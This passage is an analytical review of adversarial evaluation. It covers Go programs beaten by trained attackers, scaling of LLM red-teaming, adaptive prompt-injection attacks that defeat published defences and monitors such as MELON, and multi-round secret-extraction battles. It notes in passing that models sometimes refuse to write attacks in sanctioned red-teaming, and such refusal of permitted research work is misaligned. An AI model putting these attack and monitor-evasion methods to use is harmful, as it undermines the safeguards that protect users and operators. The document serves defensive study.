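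A more likely explanation is that the three models differ in how well they play against this particular engine. An engine playing below its full strength makes distinctive mistakes, and a model that is good at punishing them can earn a high rating without being equally good against other opponents. Any security test that uses one standard attacker or defender could have the same problem. Its scores would be accurate for that opponent but could still wrongly predict which of two systems would beat the other.

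### Go programs against opponents trained to beat them

None of the players discussed so far had trained specifically to beat the opponent they faced. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of such training. The target was KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go better than any human when it has enough time to search ahead.

Wang and colleagues kept a copy of KataGo frozen and trained a second program, the attacker, only on games against it. When choosing moves, the attacker could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal computations. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

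The contest then went through several rounds:

1. The first successful attacker exploited the end of the game. It lured KataGo into passing too early, in positions that the strict scoring rules used in training awarded to the attacker. Some Go players objected that this was a technicality.
2. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attack no longer worked.
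3. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness in the play itself. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of its groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.
4. KataGo's developers began training it on positions of this kind. That helped against the known attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained.

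Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker, yet it beat KataGo, which beats amateurs. No set of ratings can reproduce that cycle. A rating based on games against ordinary players would put the attacker far below KataGo and give it practically no chance of winning. A strong human player also learned the attacker's method by studying its games and used it to beat KataGo consistently without a program's help.

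In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues asked whether a more determined defence would hold. They tested three defences, each against an attacker newly trained to beat it:

| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the ring position | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

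Some of these defences worked well against existing attackers and would have passed a static test using them, but a new attacker still won most of its games. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of the ring but not the ring in general. These results apply to KataGo's networks from 2022 to 2023, and later versions may be harder to beat.

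The Go studies also give defenders less reason to be reassured by the spinning-top picture, in which cycles become rare near perfect play. KataGo was far stronger than any human player, but it was still far enough from perfect play for a weak specialist to beat it. Its rating predicted results well against ordinary opponents, but not against an opponent that had trained against it.

### What carries over to security

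The Go result applies most directly to targets that an attacker can copy. Anyone can download an open-weight language model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) and attack it in private for as long as they like. The same is true of much commercial security software. In these cases, neither a good score against known attacks nor high general ability gives much assurance that the target will withstand the next attack.

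A hosted model or a working network is harder to practise on than KataGo was. KataGo never changed during the attacker's training, and the attacker could lose huge numbers of games without penalty. A company can notice repeated failed attacks, block the account and repair the weakness before the attacker has learned much. The 97% win rate is therefore closer to a measure of what unlimited practice can achieve than to a forecast of how often attacks on a monitored system would succeed.

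Other differences make security harder to forecast than Go. Both Go players have the same aim and legal moves, so one rating can cover everything a player does, whereas attackers and defenders do different jobs and need separate scores. Go also has fixed rules, and even the ring attack used only legal moves on a board that KataGo could see in full. An intruder can steal a password from a supplier or phone an employee, and a test of the network's software would include neither.

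## Experiments that pair model attackers with model targets

A researcher can set one language model against another just by instructing it to attack, which takes far fewer resources than training a Go program against a single target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attacker had up to 25 attempts to get the target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests. The capability score was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and a revised version from February 2026 was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

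The attackers used four automated methods that mimic human red-teamers. Each method sets the procedure, and the attacking model writes the messages, broadly by rewording a request or trying to persuade the target to comply. The target stayed fixed, so only the attacker could adapt.

### What the score predicted in each role

Models with higher MMLU-Pro scores were better attackers and were harder to break. An attacker's success rate (ASR), averaged over targets, rose almost linearly with its score. After Panfilov's team excluded four early Llama models made by Meta, the score accounted for 83% of the variation in vulnerability among targets (R² = 0.83, a correlation of about −0.91).

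Scores on one exam-style benchmark predicted fairly well how models ranked, both as attackers and as targets. This result was not guaranteed, since attack and defence could have been nearly unrelated abilities. But the models ranged widely in size and ability. The benchmark would probably be a weaker guide among the few leading models at any moment, because their scores would differ less.

Attack success correlated more strongly with MMLU-Pro's social-science scores than with its scores in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Panfilov's team takes this as a sign that persuasion matters, and recommends that developers measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities. The evidence for that explanation is indirect, because multiple-choice questions about psychology don't require a model to persuade anyone. Models that do well in one subject also tend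 to do well in the others. With 22 attackers, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.96, so small differences between subjects could easily be due to chance.

### From score gap to success rate

Panfilov's team turned the two trends into one formula:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Logit means log-odds, and the gap is the difference between the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores, both in log-odds. Here k is the slope of the line, not the number of attempts. The team fitted a separate line for each target, and the median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

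When attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the log-odds of success are −0.79. The ASR is then 1/(1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. For an attacker at 89.8% and a target at 95%, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The attacker's log-odds are ln(0.898/0.102) = 2.18.
2. The target's log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
3. The gap is −0.77.
4. The log-odds of success are 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12.
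5. The ASR is 1/(1 + e^2.12), or about 11%.

The same median values give these forecasts for other pairings:

| Attacker's score | Target at 60% | Target at 80% | Target at 90% | Target at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 8% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 71% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 90% | 91% | 65% | 31% | 11% |
| 95% | 97% | 87% | 62% | 31% |

To succeed 50% of the time, the attacker needs a gap of 0.79/1.73, or 0.46. That means scoring about 70% against a target that scores 60%, or about 97% against one that scores 95%.

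Small differences in score near the top of the scale change the forecast a lot. If the target in the worked example scored 97% instead of 95%, the predicted ASR would fall from 11% to 5%. Prompt wording alone can cause a two-point difference in score.

The measured success rates are imprecise too. If the true rate is 31%, a measurement from 50 requests has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. So the formula can describe hundreds of pairs well on average but any single pair only roughly.

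### Is it really the gap that matters?

A good fit for one target shows that better-scoring attackers succeed more often against that target, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the gap between attacker and target scores predicts success. The target's score is constant, so subtracting it from every attacker's score only shifts the line sideways. Subtracting any other constant would give an equally good fit.

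The gap predicts ASR across targets only if b is roughly the same for all of them and a one-point change in log-odds affects ASR equally whether it is the attacker's or the target's. If the attacker's log-odds were instead weighted by 1.73 and the target's by 1, with b unchanged, two models at 50% would still give an ASR of 31%. Two models at 90% would give 69%, although the gap would again be zero. With these invented numbers, general progress would steadily favour attackers, whereas the gap formula predicts no change.

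The comparison between targets (R² = 0.83) is the main evidence that the target's score belongs in the formula, but it has a confounder. Newer models generally score higher, and their developers have had more time to learn how to train them to refuse harmful requests. A target's score could therefore predict its resistance partly because it indicates when the model was made and who made it.

A curve fitted to one model family also held for closed frontier targets, which are leading models whose developers don't release the trained parameters. This is stronger evidence because it tests transfer, the hardest of the three kinds of prediction, and the formula could have failed. But the test used the same methods and the same sort of requests, so it supports forecasts for new targets more than forecasts for new kinds of attack.

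### The early Llama models and safety training

The four excluded Llama models resisted attack better than their scores would predict. The likely reason is unusually heavy safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without making it better at exam questions. Such training would lower b in the formula. If b were −2.79 instead of −0.79, an attacker with the same score as the target would succeed about 6% of the time instead of 31%.

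Fitting a separate line to each target partly answers the objection, because each target can then have its own b. But a new model's b is unknown until somebody has attacked it, and by then the score is less useful for forecasting. The R² of 0.83 was calculated after the researchers removed the targets for which the score works worst. A buyer can't tell in advance which models those are, and would presumably be most interested in them.

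Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, give further reason to think that much of a model's resistance to attack comes from safety training. They trained models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, but gave them no training against attacks. A program then added text to the end of each input to make the model change its answer. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly beforehand, so that ordinary mistakes would not be mistaken for successful attacks.

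Size alone did not reliably protect a model. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. But when the task was spotting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when models compared the lengths of two words.

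The exception was a test in which chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful questions. Larger models were consistently harder to break in this test. The chat versions had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each safety example. If so, a high capability score may indicate that safety training will work well, but it doesn't measure how much safety training the developer has done.

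### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A separate safety score may not fill this gap. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities and training compute, to test how far the benchmarks measure something separate. Many of them correlated highly with capability. A developer can therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

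A benchmark of this kind adds little to a forecast that already includes MMLU-Pro, because it mostly repeats the same information. A safety score can identify targets like the early Llama models only if it differs from what general capability would predict. But as *Safetywashing* also points out, a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test full of random errors would also correlate poorly.

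### The best result over many tries

Panfilov's team credited each pair with its best result over the methods and attempts. This makes sense because a real attacker would keep whichever approach worked, but it gives a higher success rate than any one attempt would. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 31% chance of success over 25 attempts would correspond to about 1.5% per attempt.

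Choosing among methods also raises the figure. Suppose each of four methods would succeed on 20% of requests in the long run. Crediting the pair with the best method's result on 50 requests would raise the expected rate to about 26% through luck alone. Counting a request as broken if any method broke it would give 59%, provided the methods succeeded independently.

The number of attempts can also change how far apart two attacks appear. Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes two curves for the chance of at least one unsafe answer in n samples from a model. With a weak attack or none, the chance of still having no success shrinks as a power of n:

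C × n^(−ν)

With a stronger attack, an exponential term speeds this up:

C × n^(−ν) × e^(−μn)

If C = 0.95, ν = 0.3 and, for the strong attack, μ = 0.05, and the curves hold from the first sample, the weak attack succeeds 5% of the time with one sample and the strong one 10%. With 25 samples, they succeed 64% and 90% of the time, and with 100, 76% and almost 100%. A slope fitted at 25 attempts, like Panfilov's 1.73, therefore may not hold at one attempt or at a thousand.

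*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats each attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. By its criteria, two rates can be meaningfully compared if the comparison is conceptually coherent and each measurement is valid. Panfilov's grid has an advantage here because every attacker-target pair faced the same 50 requests and the same limit on attempts. That advantage doesn't extend to comparisons with rates from other laboratories that used different requests and a different definition of success.

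### Attackers that follow set procedures

In these experiments, a capable attacker could write better messages but could not devise a new method. This restriction makes the comparison between models fair, but it also means the score predicts how well a model carries out four known procedures, which may differ from how well it would attack if it could choose its own method. Panfilov's team chose methods that mimic human red-teamers, so the results apply most directly to that style of attack.

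Training can improve an attacker largely independently of its general ability. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes attackers based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The average ASR on kinds of harmful goals absent from training was 20.87% for the original model and 37.8% for the best trained version.

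In Panfilov's formula, an improvement of that size is equivalent to widening the gap by 0.48. An attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro would have to reach about 71% to get the same benefit. Training a model to attack would not obviously make it better at exam questions, so the trained version could score about the same as the original. The conversion is rough because the targets and requests were different. The 37.8% also comes from the best of several trained versions, and the automatic detectors sometimes checked for a goal other than the attacker's.

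An attacker can improve without any training if it gets a better way to develop its attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), a report on training attackers through self-play, describes an experiment with a frozen attacking model. In one condition, the model produced many attacks and kept the best. In the other, it could try out drafts on the target before submitting a final version. Success rose with the number of calls to the target in both conditions, but trying out drafts worked better for the same number of calls, and its advantage grew with more calls. Because both conditions used the same attacking model, its capability scores could not have predicted the difference.

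An attacker's success also depends on what it can see. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, split automated red-teaming into explaining why an attack failed and writing the next one. Attacks worked better when the target gave the explanation, because it had access to its own observations, constraints and reasoning. Removing the reasoning reduced attack success by 6% to 17%. A separate model was better than the target at writing the next attack. An outside attacker would often lack this access to the target, since a company can hide its model's reasoning or end the conversation.

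All this concerns the condition that contestants compete on equal terms. Panfilov's team designed their experiments to meet that condition, which is why the score has such a clear effect in their data. Outside the laboratory, two attackers with the same score may differ greatly in training, tools and access to the target.

### People as attackers with a test score

The attacker at 89.8% in the worked example represents a human expert. On that basis, Panfilov's team suggests that human red-teamers may become ineffective as models surpass them. The formula can't make this much more certain, because none of the 22 attackers was a person.

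No individual is likely to score 89.8% across all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, and a talented jailbreaker might score far lower. The forecast depends heavily on the score assumed for the human attacker. Against a target at 95%, the formula gives 3% for an attacker at 80%, 11% at 89.8% and 70% at 98%. The exam score also doesn't account for a person's ability to use a language model as an assistant, share tricks with others, and spend weeks on a single target. Public competitions with human attackers have found only weak correlations between a target's capability and its resistance.

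The broader argument doesn't need an exact human score. If developers keep making models more capable and safety training keeps pace, any attacker whose ability stays fixed should do worse over time. Panfilov's team also concludes that models already in use should become easier to attack. An old target's score stays the same while new open models become better attackers, so under the formula the expected ASR against it rises every year. For example, the expected ASR against a target that scores 80% is 31% for an attacker that also scores 80% and 87% for one that scores 95%.

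### Newer models

The models in the 600 pairs date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the full grid with the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which compares attackers against a single target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The attackers used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. All attackers used the same fixed collection of strategies, and none could see the target's reasoning.

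Gemini 4 Argon also took part as an attacker. It was better than weaker models at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task, and at wording the instruction so that the target did not become suspicious. The paper reports the attackers' success alongside their scores on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, and suggests that the two abilities are correlated.

That agrees with Panfilov's result for attackers, and a hacking score is arguably closer to the attacker's task than an exam score is. But the comparison has only five attackers, so under the usual two-sided test, the rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if both measures put them in exactly the same order. It also has only one target, so it can't show whether a target's own score predicts its resistance.

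*ACEA* (2026) tested an attacking system against a target protected by a separate defence, which consists of a model and a framework around it, and varied both the target and its protection. Replacing the defending model with a weaker one changed nothing while the framework stayed the same. Weakening the framework let some attacks through, and the choice of model made a difference only then.

The choice of target had the largest effect. With the weakest defence, the attack succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against the most vulnerable target and in none against another. Some of this difference may come from the attacker, which was in a different state for the runs against one of the four targets. Three runs of the same pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, so a forecaster with only one of these runs could have judged the target either safe or moderately vulnerable.

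### Compute spent on attack and on defence

The capability gap does not measure the resources each side uses. Howe and colleagues measured these directly, as the computing power used for attack and defence. Their defence was adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model, adds the attacks to its training data and retrains it. Running the automated attacks for more rounds could make them stronger.

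Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, against both trained and untrained targets. Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute the attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender used more compute for training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size they studied, meaning that when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacks would therefore succeed more often.

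If the slope were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much to stay at 2%. An attacker who also spent four times as much would then do better than before. Equal gains don't cancel in this case, and a forecast based only on the gap in ability would miss the attacker's improvement.

Larger models did shift the balance towards the defender. They needed fewer examples to learn a defence, though more compute, and they often coped better with kinds of attack they had not been trained on. The attacker also needed more compute to reach the same 2% success rate against a larger model. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. They extrapolate from models of at most 14 billion parameters, and their comparison rests mainly on classification tasks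 such as spam detection.

A developer only has to do adversarial training once to protect the model on every input, whereas an attacker has to run a new attack for each input it wants the model to get wrong. Someone who needs thousands of spam emails to get through would therefore need a lot of compute even where the slope favours attack, while someone who needs a single harmful answer only has to run the attack once.

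## Experiments that compare fixed tests with adaptive opponents

The developer of a defence for language models usually reports how often known attacks get past it. This test is fixed, and its attacks are older than the defence. Its results still seem more relevant to a contest between attackers and defenders than an exam score does, because they come from real attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, tuning the method to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

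Researchers had already proposed many defences to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong label. Nasr and colleagues cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, among the studies that broke such defences with variants of known attacks. They think language-model defences are tested less well now than image defences were a decade ago, because many developers reuse old lists of attacks or run a general attack program without adapting it.

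### How the attacks adapted

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to write the next ones. In the search version, one language model rewrote earlier attempts based on the target's replies, and another graded the attempts from 1 to 10. Search could query the target up to 800 times per task. A version based on reinforcement learning also retrained the attacking model during the attack.

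The defences fall into four groups:

| Type of defence | How it works | ASR of the tuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers keep the model on the user's task | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Training | The developer retrains the model on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | 90% for Protect AI and Model Armor, 94% for PromptGuard, 71% for PIGuard |
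| Secret check | A hidden test shows whether the input has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for MELON; the attack on Data Sentinel worked in every case |

The filtering results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which type of defence is best.

Attacks on the defence MELON give a rough measure of how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Without any information about how MELON worked, a search-based attack succeeded against it 76% of the time on the model Llama 3.3 70B. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attack a full description of MELON, the rate rose to 95%.

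In the attack on Data Sentinel, the attacking model did badly at first, found a few partly successful texts midway through training, and then improved quickly. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before the model improved and wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

These rates apply to a patient attacker with plenty of computing power. The search method also used each filter's confidence score, which a company could easily hide. Like the attacks on KataGo, these attacks show what an attacker can achieve with extended practice against a target that doesn't react.

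Nasr and colleagues also left one type of defence, "plan-then-execute" systems, out of the search experiments. In these systems, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside material. Planted instructions therefore can't change the plan, and search would have been certain to fail on most of the chosen tasks. In such cases, a low ASR on a fixed test should stay low against an adaptive attacker, because it results from the system's design. However, these systems can handle only a limited range of tasks.

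### Does the fixed test still rank the defences?

A fixed test could give ASRs that are far too low and still put the defences in the right order. Nasr and colleagues published enough figures to check this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in simulated office and travel tasks. They tested four models with seven defences and with none, which makes 32 combinations. Each faced both a standard attack template and the search attack. Some of the results were:

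| System | ASR of the fixed template | ASR of search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (retrained Llama) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

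Across all 32 combinations, the rank correlation between the two success rates is about 0.75. The fixed template was therefore a fairly good guide to which systems were harder to break, but useless for estimating how often an adaptive attack would succeed. Much of the correlation comes from GPT-5 Mini, which resisted both attacks better than the other models. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.53. The combinations also share models and defences, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent tests.

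The ranking is least useful among the systems that look safest. Twelve combinations had an ASR of 0% on the fixed template, but search succeeded against them 47% to 89% of the time. Two others scored 1% on the template, but search succeeded 61% of the time against one and 99% against the other. Scores saturate at the bottom of the scale too, so a buyer would learn almost nothing by comparing defences that all report near-zero rates.

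Success rates alone understate what some defences achieve, because they leave out how many queries an attack needs. MetaSecAlign's training cut the fixed template's ASR from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's ASR only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of queries for a successful attack from 14 to 37. That delay would help little against an attacker who can query the system freely, but it could matter if the operator notices and blocks repeated attempts.

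Some defences that resisted attacks also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the model completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its AgentDojo tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best. Reporting the attack success rate without the task completion rate can make a defence look better than it is.

### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo agents. Participants could watch the agent's actions and revise their text, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. The participants and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search program succeeded on 69%.

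This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each combination and search had only one run. But search did better than two of the three participants who attempted all 29 combinations. The best of the three succeeded on 75%. An automated attacker may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for one skilled person, but it probably understates what a crowd can do.

Success rates per submission were much lower, and they are a poor way to compare defences. On one task, 24% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the PromptGuard filter on and 9% with it off. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants chose what to attack and how often, so the two rates may reflect different people with different amounts of practice. For GPT-5 behind Protect AI, the success rate per submission rounds to zero, yet participants eventually beat every challenge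 in the contest.

### What attackers learn between rounds

A tuned attack gets more attempts than a fixed one and learns from them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the effects of these two advantages using Security Arena, a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model reviews a scientific paper and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can see its earlier attempts and the defender's answers. The defender starts each round afresh, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

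Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the end of round 15, the rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and they were still rising. A single-round test would have shown attack success rates close to zero against all three models.

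More attempts alone could explain some of that increase. About three in 945 first-round attempts succeeded, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would give an overall ASR of about 5%, compared with the 11% that Jain and colleagues observed. But three successes are too few for a reliable estimate, so they tested the effect of learning directly on three scenarios. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their history and none of 36 when they could not. Learning from earlier attempts was therefore essential in these scenarios, and a formula that assumes independent attempts would not account for it.

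Defenders also did better when they remembered earlier rounds. In another test on three scenarios, with Opus as the attacker, the ASR was 57.4% against defenders that started afresh each round and 31.5% against defenders that remembered. Giving the attacker instructions written for a continuing conversation did not help it, with an ASR of 14.8%. The model's capability score is the same with and without memory. However, an operator may not get the benefit of memory if an attacker can start a new conversation or open another account.

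The size of the jump between round 1 and round 15 depends partly on how Jain and colleagues built the benchmark. They revised scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which would tend to make later rounds look important. They also favoured scenarios in which the models' capability affected the result. This objection applies less to the history test, because both groups of attackers faced the same scenarios.

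### Why old attacks make a poor fixed test

A developer could try to capture what adaptive attackers learn by saving their successful attacks and replaying them against other models. Jain and colleagues tried this with the inputs from 62 successful battles. The inputs worked in 67% of trials against the model originally attacked, but in only 12% against the other two models.

The results also depended on which model the attacks were developed against. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A new model can therefore look safe against a list of old attacks just because they were developed on a different model. A third of the replays failed even against the original target, so replaying a successful attack only once can also miss a vulnerability.

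### Similar totals and different weaknesses

The battles between the three models gave these success rates, with 105 battles for each pairing:

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14% | 15% | 21% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 7% | 23% | 12% |
| Overall | 8% | 10% | 17% | 11% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, was the easiest to break, as a capability score would probably have predicted. But it was a better attacker than GPT-5.4, winning 38 battles while GPT-5.4 won 17. This may be because models sometimes refuse to write attacks, which Jain and colleagues list as a limit on what their attackers could discover. If so, safety training could make a capable model look like a weak attacker, and removing that training might produce very different results.

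Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar defensive totals, and the difference could easily be due to chance, but they were weak in different scenarios. In the scenario with the previous user's password, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 battles and GPT-5.4 in 1. In a scenario about customer-support tickets, GPT-5.4 lost 13 of 15 battles and Opus lost 8.

The contrast between Opus and Gemini was sharper, and Jain and colleagues confirmed it with more battles:

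| Scenario | Attacks that beat Opus 4.6 | Attacks that beat GPT-5.4 | Attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a previous user's password | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Resisting false authority in a paper review | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Gemini's overall ASR was about twice Opus's, but Gemini was much better at protecting the password. A company that needs an assistant to keep secrets would therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on overall ASR. When an attacker can pick the task, the target's worst scenario matters more than its average. Jain and colleagues chose these two extreme scenarios after seeing the first results, so most differences between the models are probably smaller.

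Even the models' ranking by overall ASR depends on the scoring rule. The main rule often didn't count a secret that appeared inside a refusal. When Jain and colleagues counted prohibited text anywhere in the output, Opus's ASR rose from 7.9% to 15.2% and GPT-5.4's from 9.5% to 10.8%, so GPT-5.4 then had the lower rate. The broader rule overcounts, however, because it includes cases where the defender merely repeats text that the attacker supplied.

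### Changing the defence without changing the model

A paragraph added to the defender's instructions told the model to trust the original material over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. They fell from 13 of 45 to zero in the paper-review scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The added paragraph helped against false authority but not against the different weakness in the password scenario.

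An open competition tested the effect of the harness more broadly. Participants submitted 21 attacking and 20 defending harnesses, and the organisers added a baseline for each role. Every harness used the same model, gpt-oss-20b. Across 17,584 scored battles, the ASR differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending harnesses and by 23.3 points between the best and worst attacking harnesses. If the battles were spread evenly, each harness took part in about 800, so chance can explain only a small part of these ranges.

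A capability score for gpt-oss-20b could not have predicted any of this variation. The three leading models, all using one harness, differed by only 9 points as defenders. The comparison is loose because the competition used a weaker model and allowed only ten rounds. Still, it suggests that a buyer who compares only models could miss a larger difference between harnesses.

### Network defenders and a more aggressive attacker

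In computer-network defence, one fixed test is CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network in which a team of software agents tries to limit the damage from an intruder. The intruder follows a script that sets the probability of each next action. Scores are negative, and a defender loses points when users can't work, services go down or the attacker does damage.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Both learned their methods by reinforcement learning. Besides the standard attacker, Rice and colleagues tested them against one they called Wrecker. It has the same possible actions, but it tries to take control of machines sooner, returns to those it already controls and spends more of its time on damage. The average scores per episode were:

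| Defender | Standard attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points to Wrecker as in the standard test, so the standard scores didn't indicate how bad the damage could be. But H-MARL Expert stayed ahead by a similar proportion. As with the defences on AgentDojo, the standard test predicted the defenders' ranking better than it predicted their scores.

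This is limited evidence about adaptive contests because Wrecker also follows a script. Rice and colleagues set its probabilities by hand, and it doesn't learn how KEEP or H-MARL Expert behaves. The comparison is therefore between two fixed tests of different severity. An attacker trained against one defender could reverse the defenders' ranking. With only two defenders, the ranking also had a 50% chance of staying the same by luck.

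H-MARL Expert's lead may not have meant the same thing in both tests. The simulator deducts a point each time a defender orders a machine restored from a clean copy, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. Against the standard attacker, this penalty accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so most of the lead came from restoring fewer machines. Against Wrecker, it accounts for about 33 of 273 points, and most of the lead came from losing fewer points to the attack and its effects on users.

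Rice and colleagues also added a supervisor that knew exactly which machines the attacker had compromised and ordered them restored. The supervisor improved KEEP's score by about 12 points against the standard attacker and by 625 against Wrecker. No real supervisor would have perfect knowledge, but the result shows that testing against a mild attacker can make a useful safeguard look pointless.

Further training against Wrecker helped KEEP much less. Its average gains in three attempts ranged from 26 to 109 points, compared with a loss of more than 1,100. The gains also varied considerably when Rice and colleagues repeated the evaluation. Training a defender against the new attacker doesn't guarantee that it will catch up.

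### Noise on the leaderboard

A CAGE 4 score can change even when the attacker and defender stay the same. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the official evaluation doesn't fix those random choices. Rice and colleagues found that the random choices accounted for about 89% of the variation in KEEP's results between episodes. The average over the usual 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two evaluations of the same program differed by as much as 14.9 points.

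The top two entries on the public leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, the standard error of the difference is about 8.9 points, nearly twice the gap, so the leaderboard can't show which entry is better even against the standard attacker. The scores are both close together (range restriction) and noisy (measurement error), and more evaluation runs could fix at least the noise. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is large enough to be reliable.

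### When both sides revise their methods

Most of these experiments let only the attacker learn. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describe a loop in which both sides act in turn:

1. An attacking agent looks for a vulnerability in a web application and exploits it.
2. It writes a report that identifies the faulty code and explains how the attack worked.
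3. A defending agent uses the report to repair the code, with up to three more tries if the first repair fails.
4. The system checks that the attack no longer works and that the application still does, and the next round begins.

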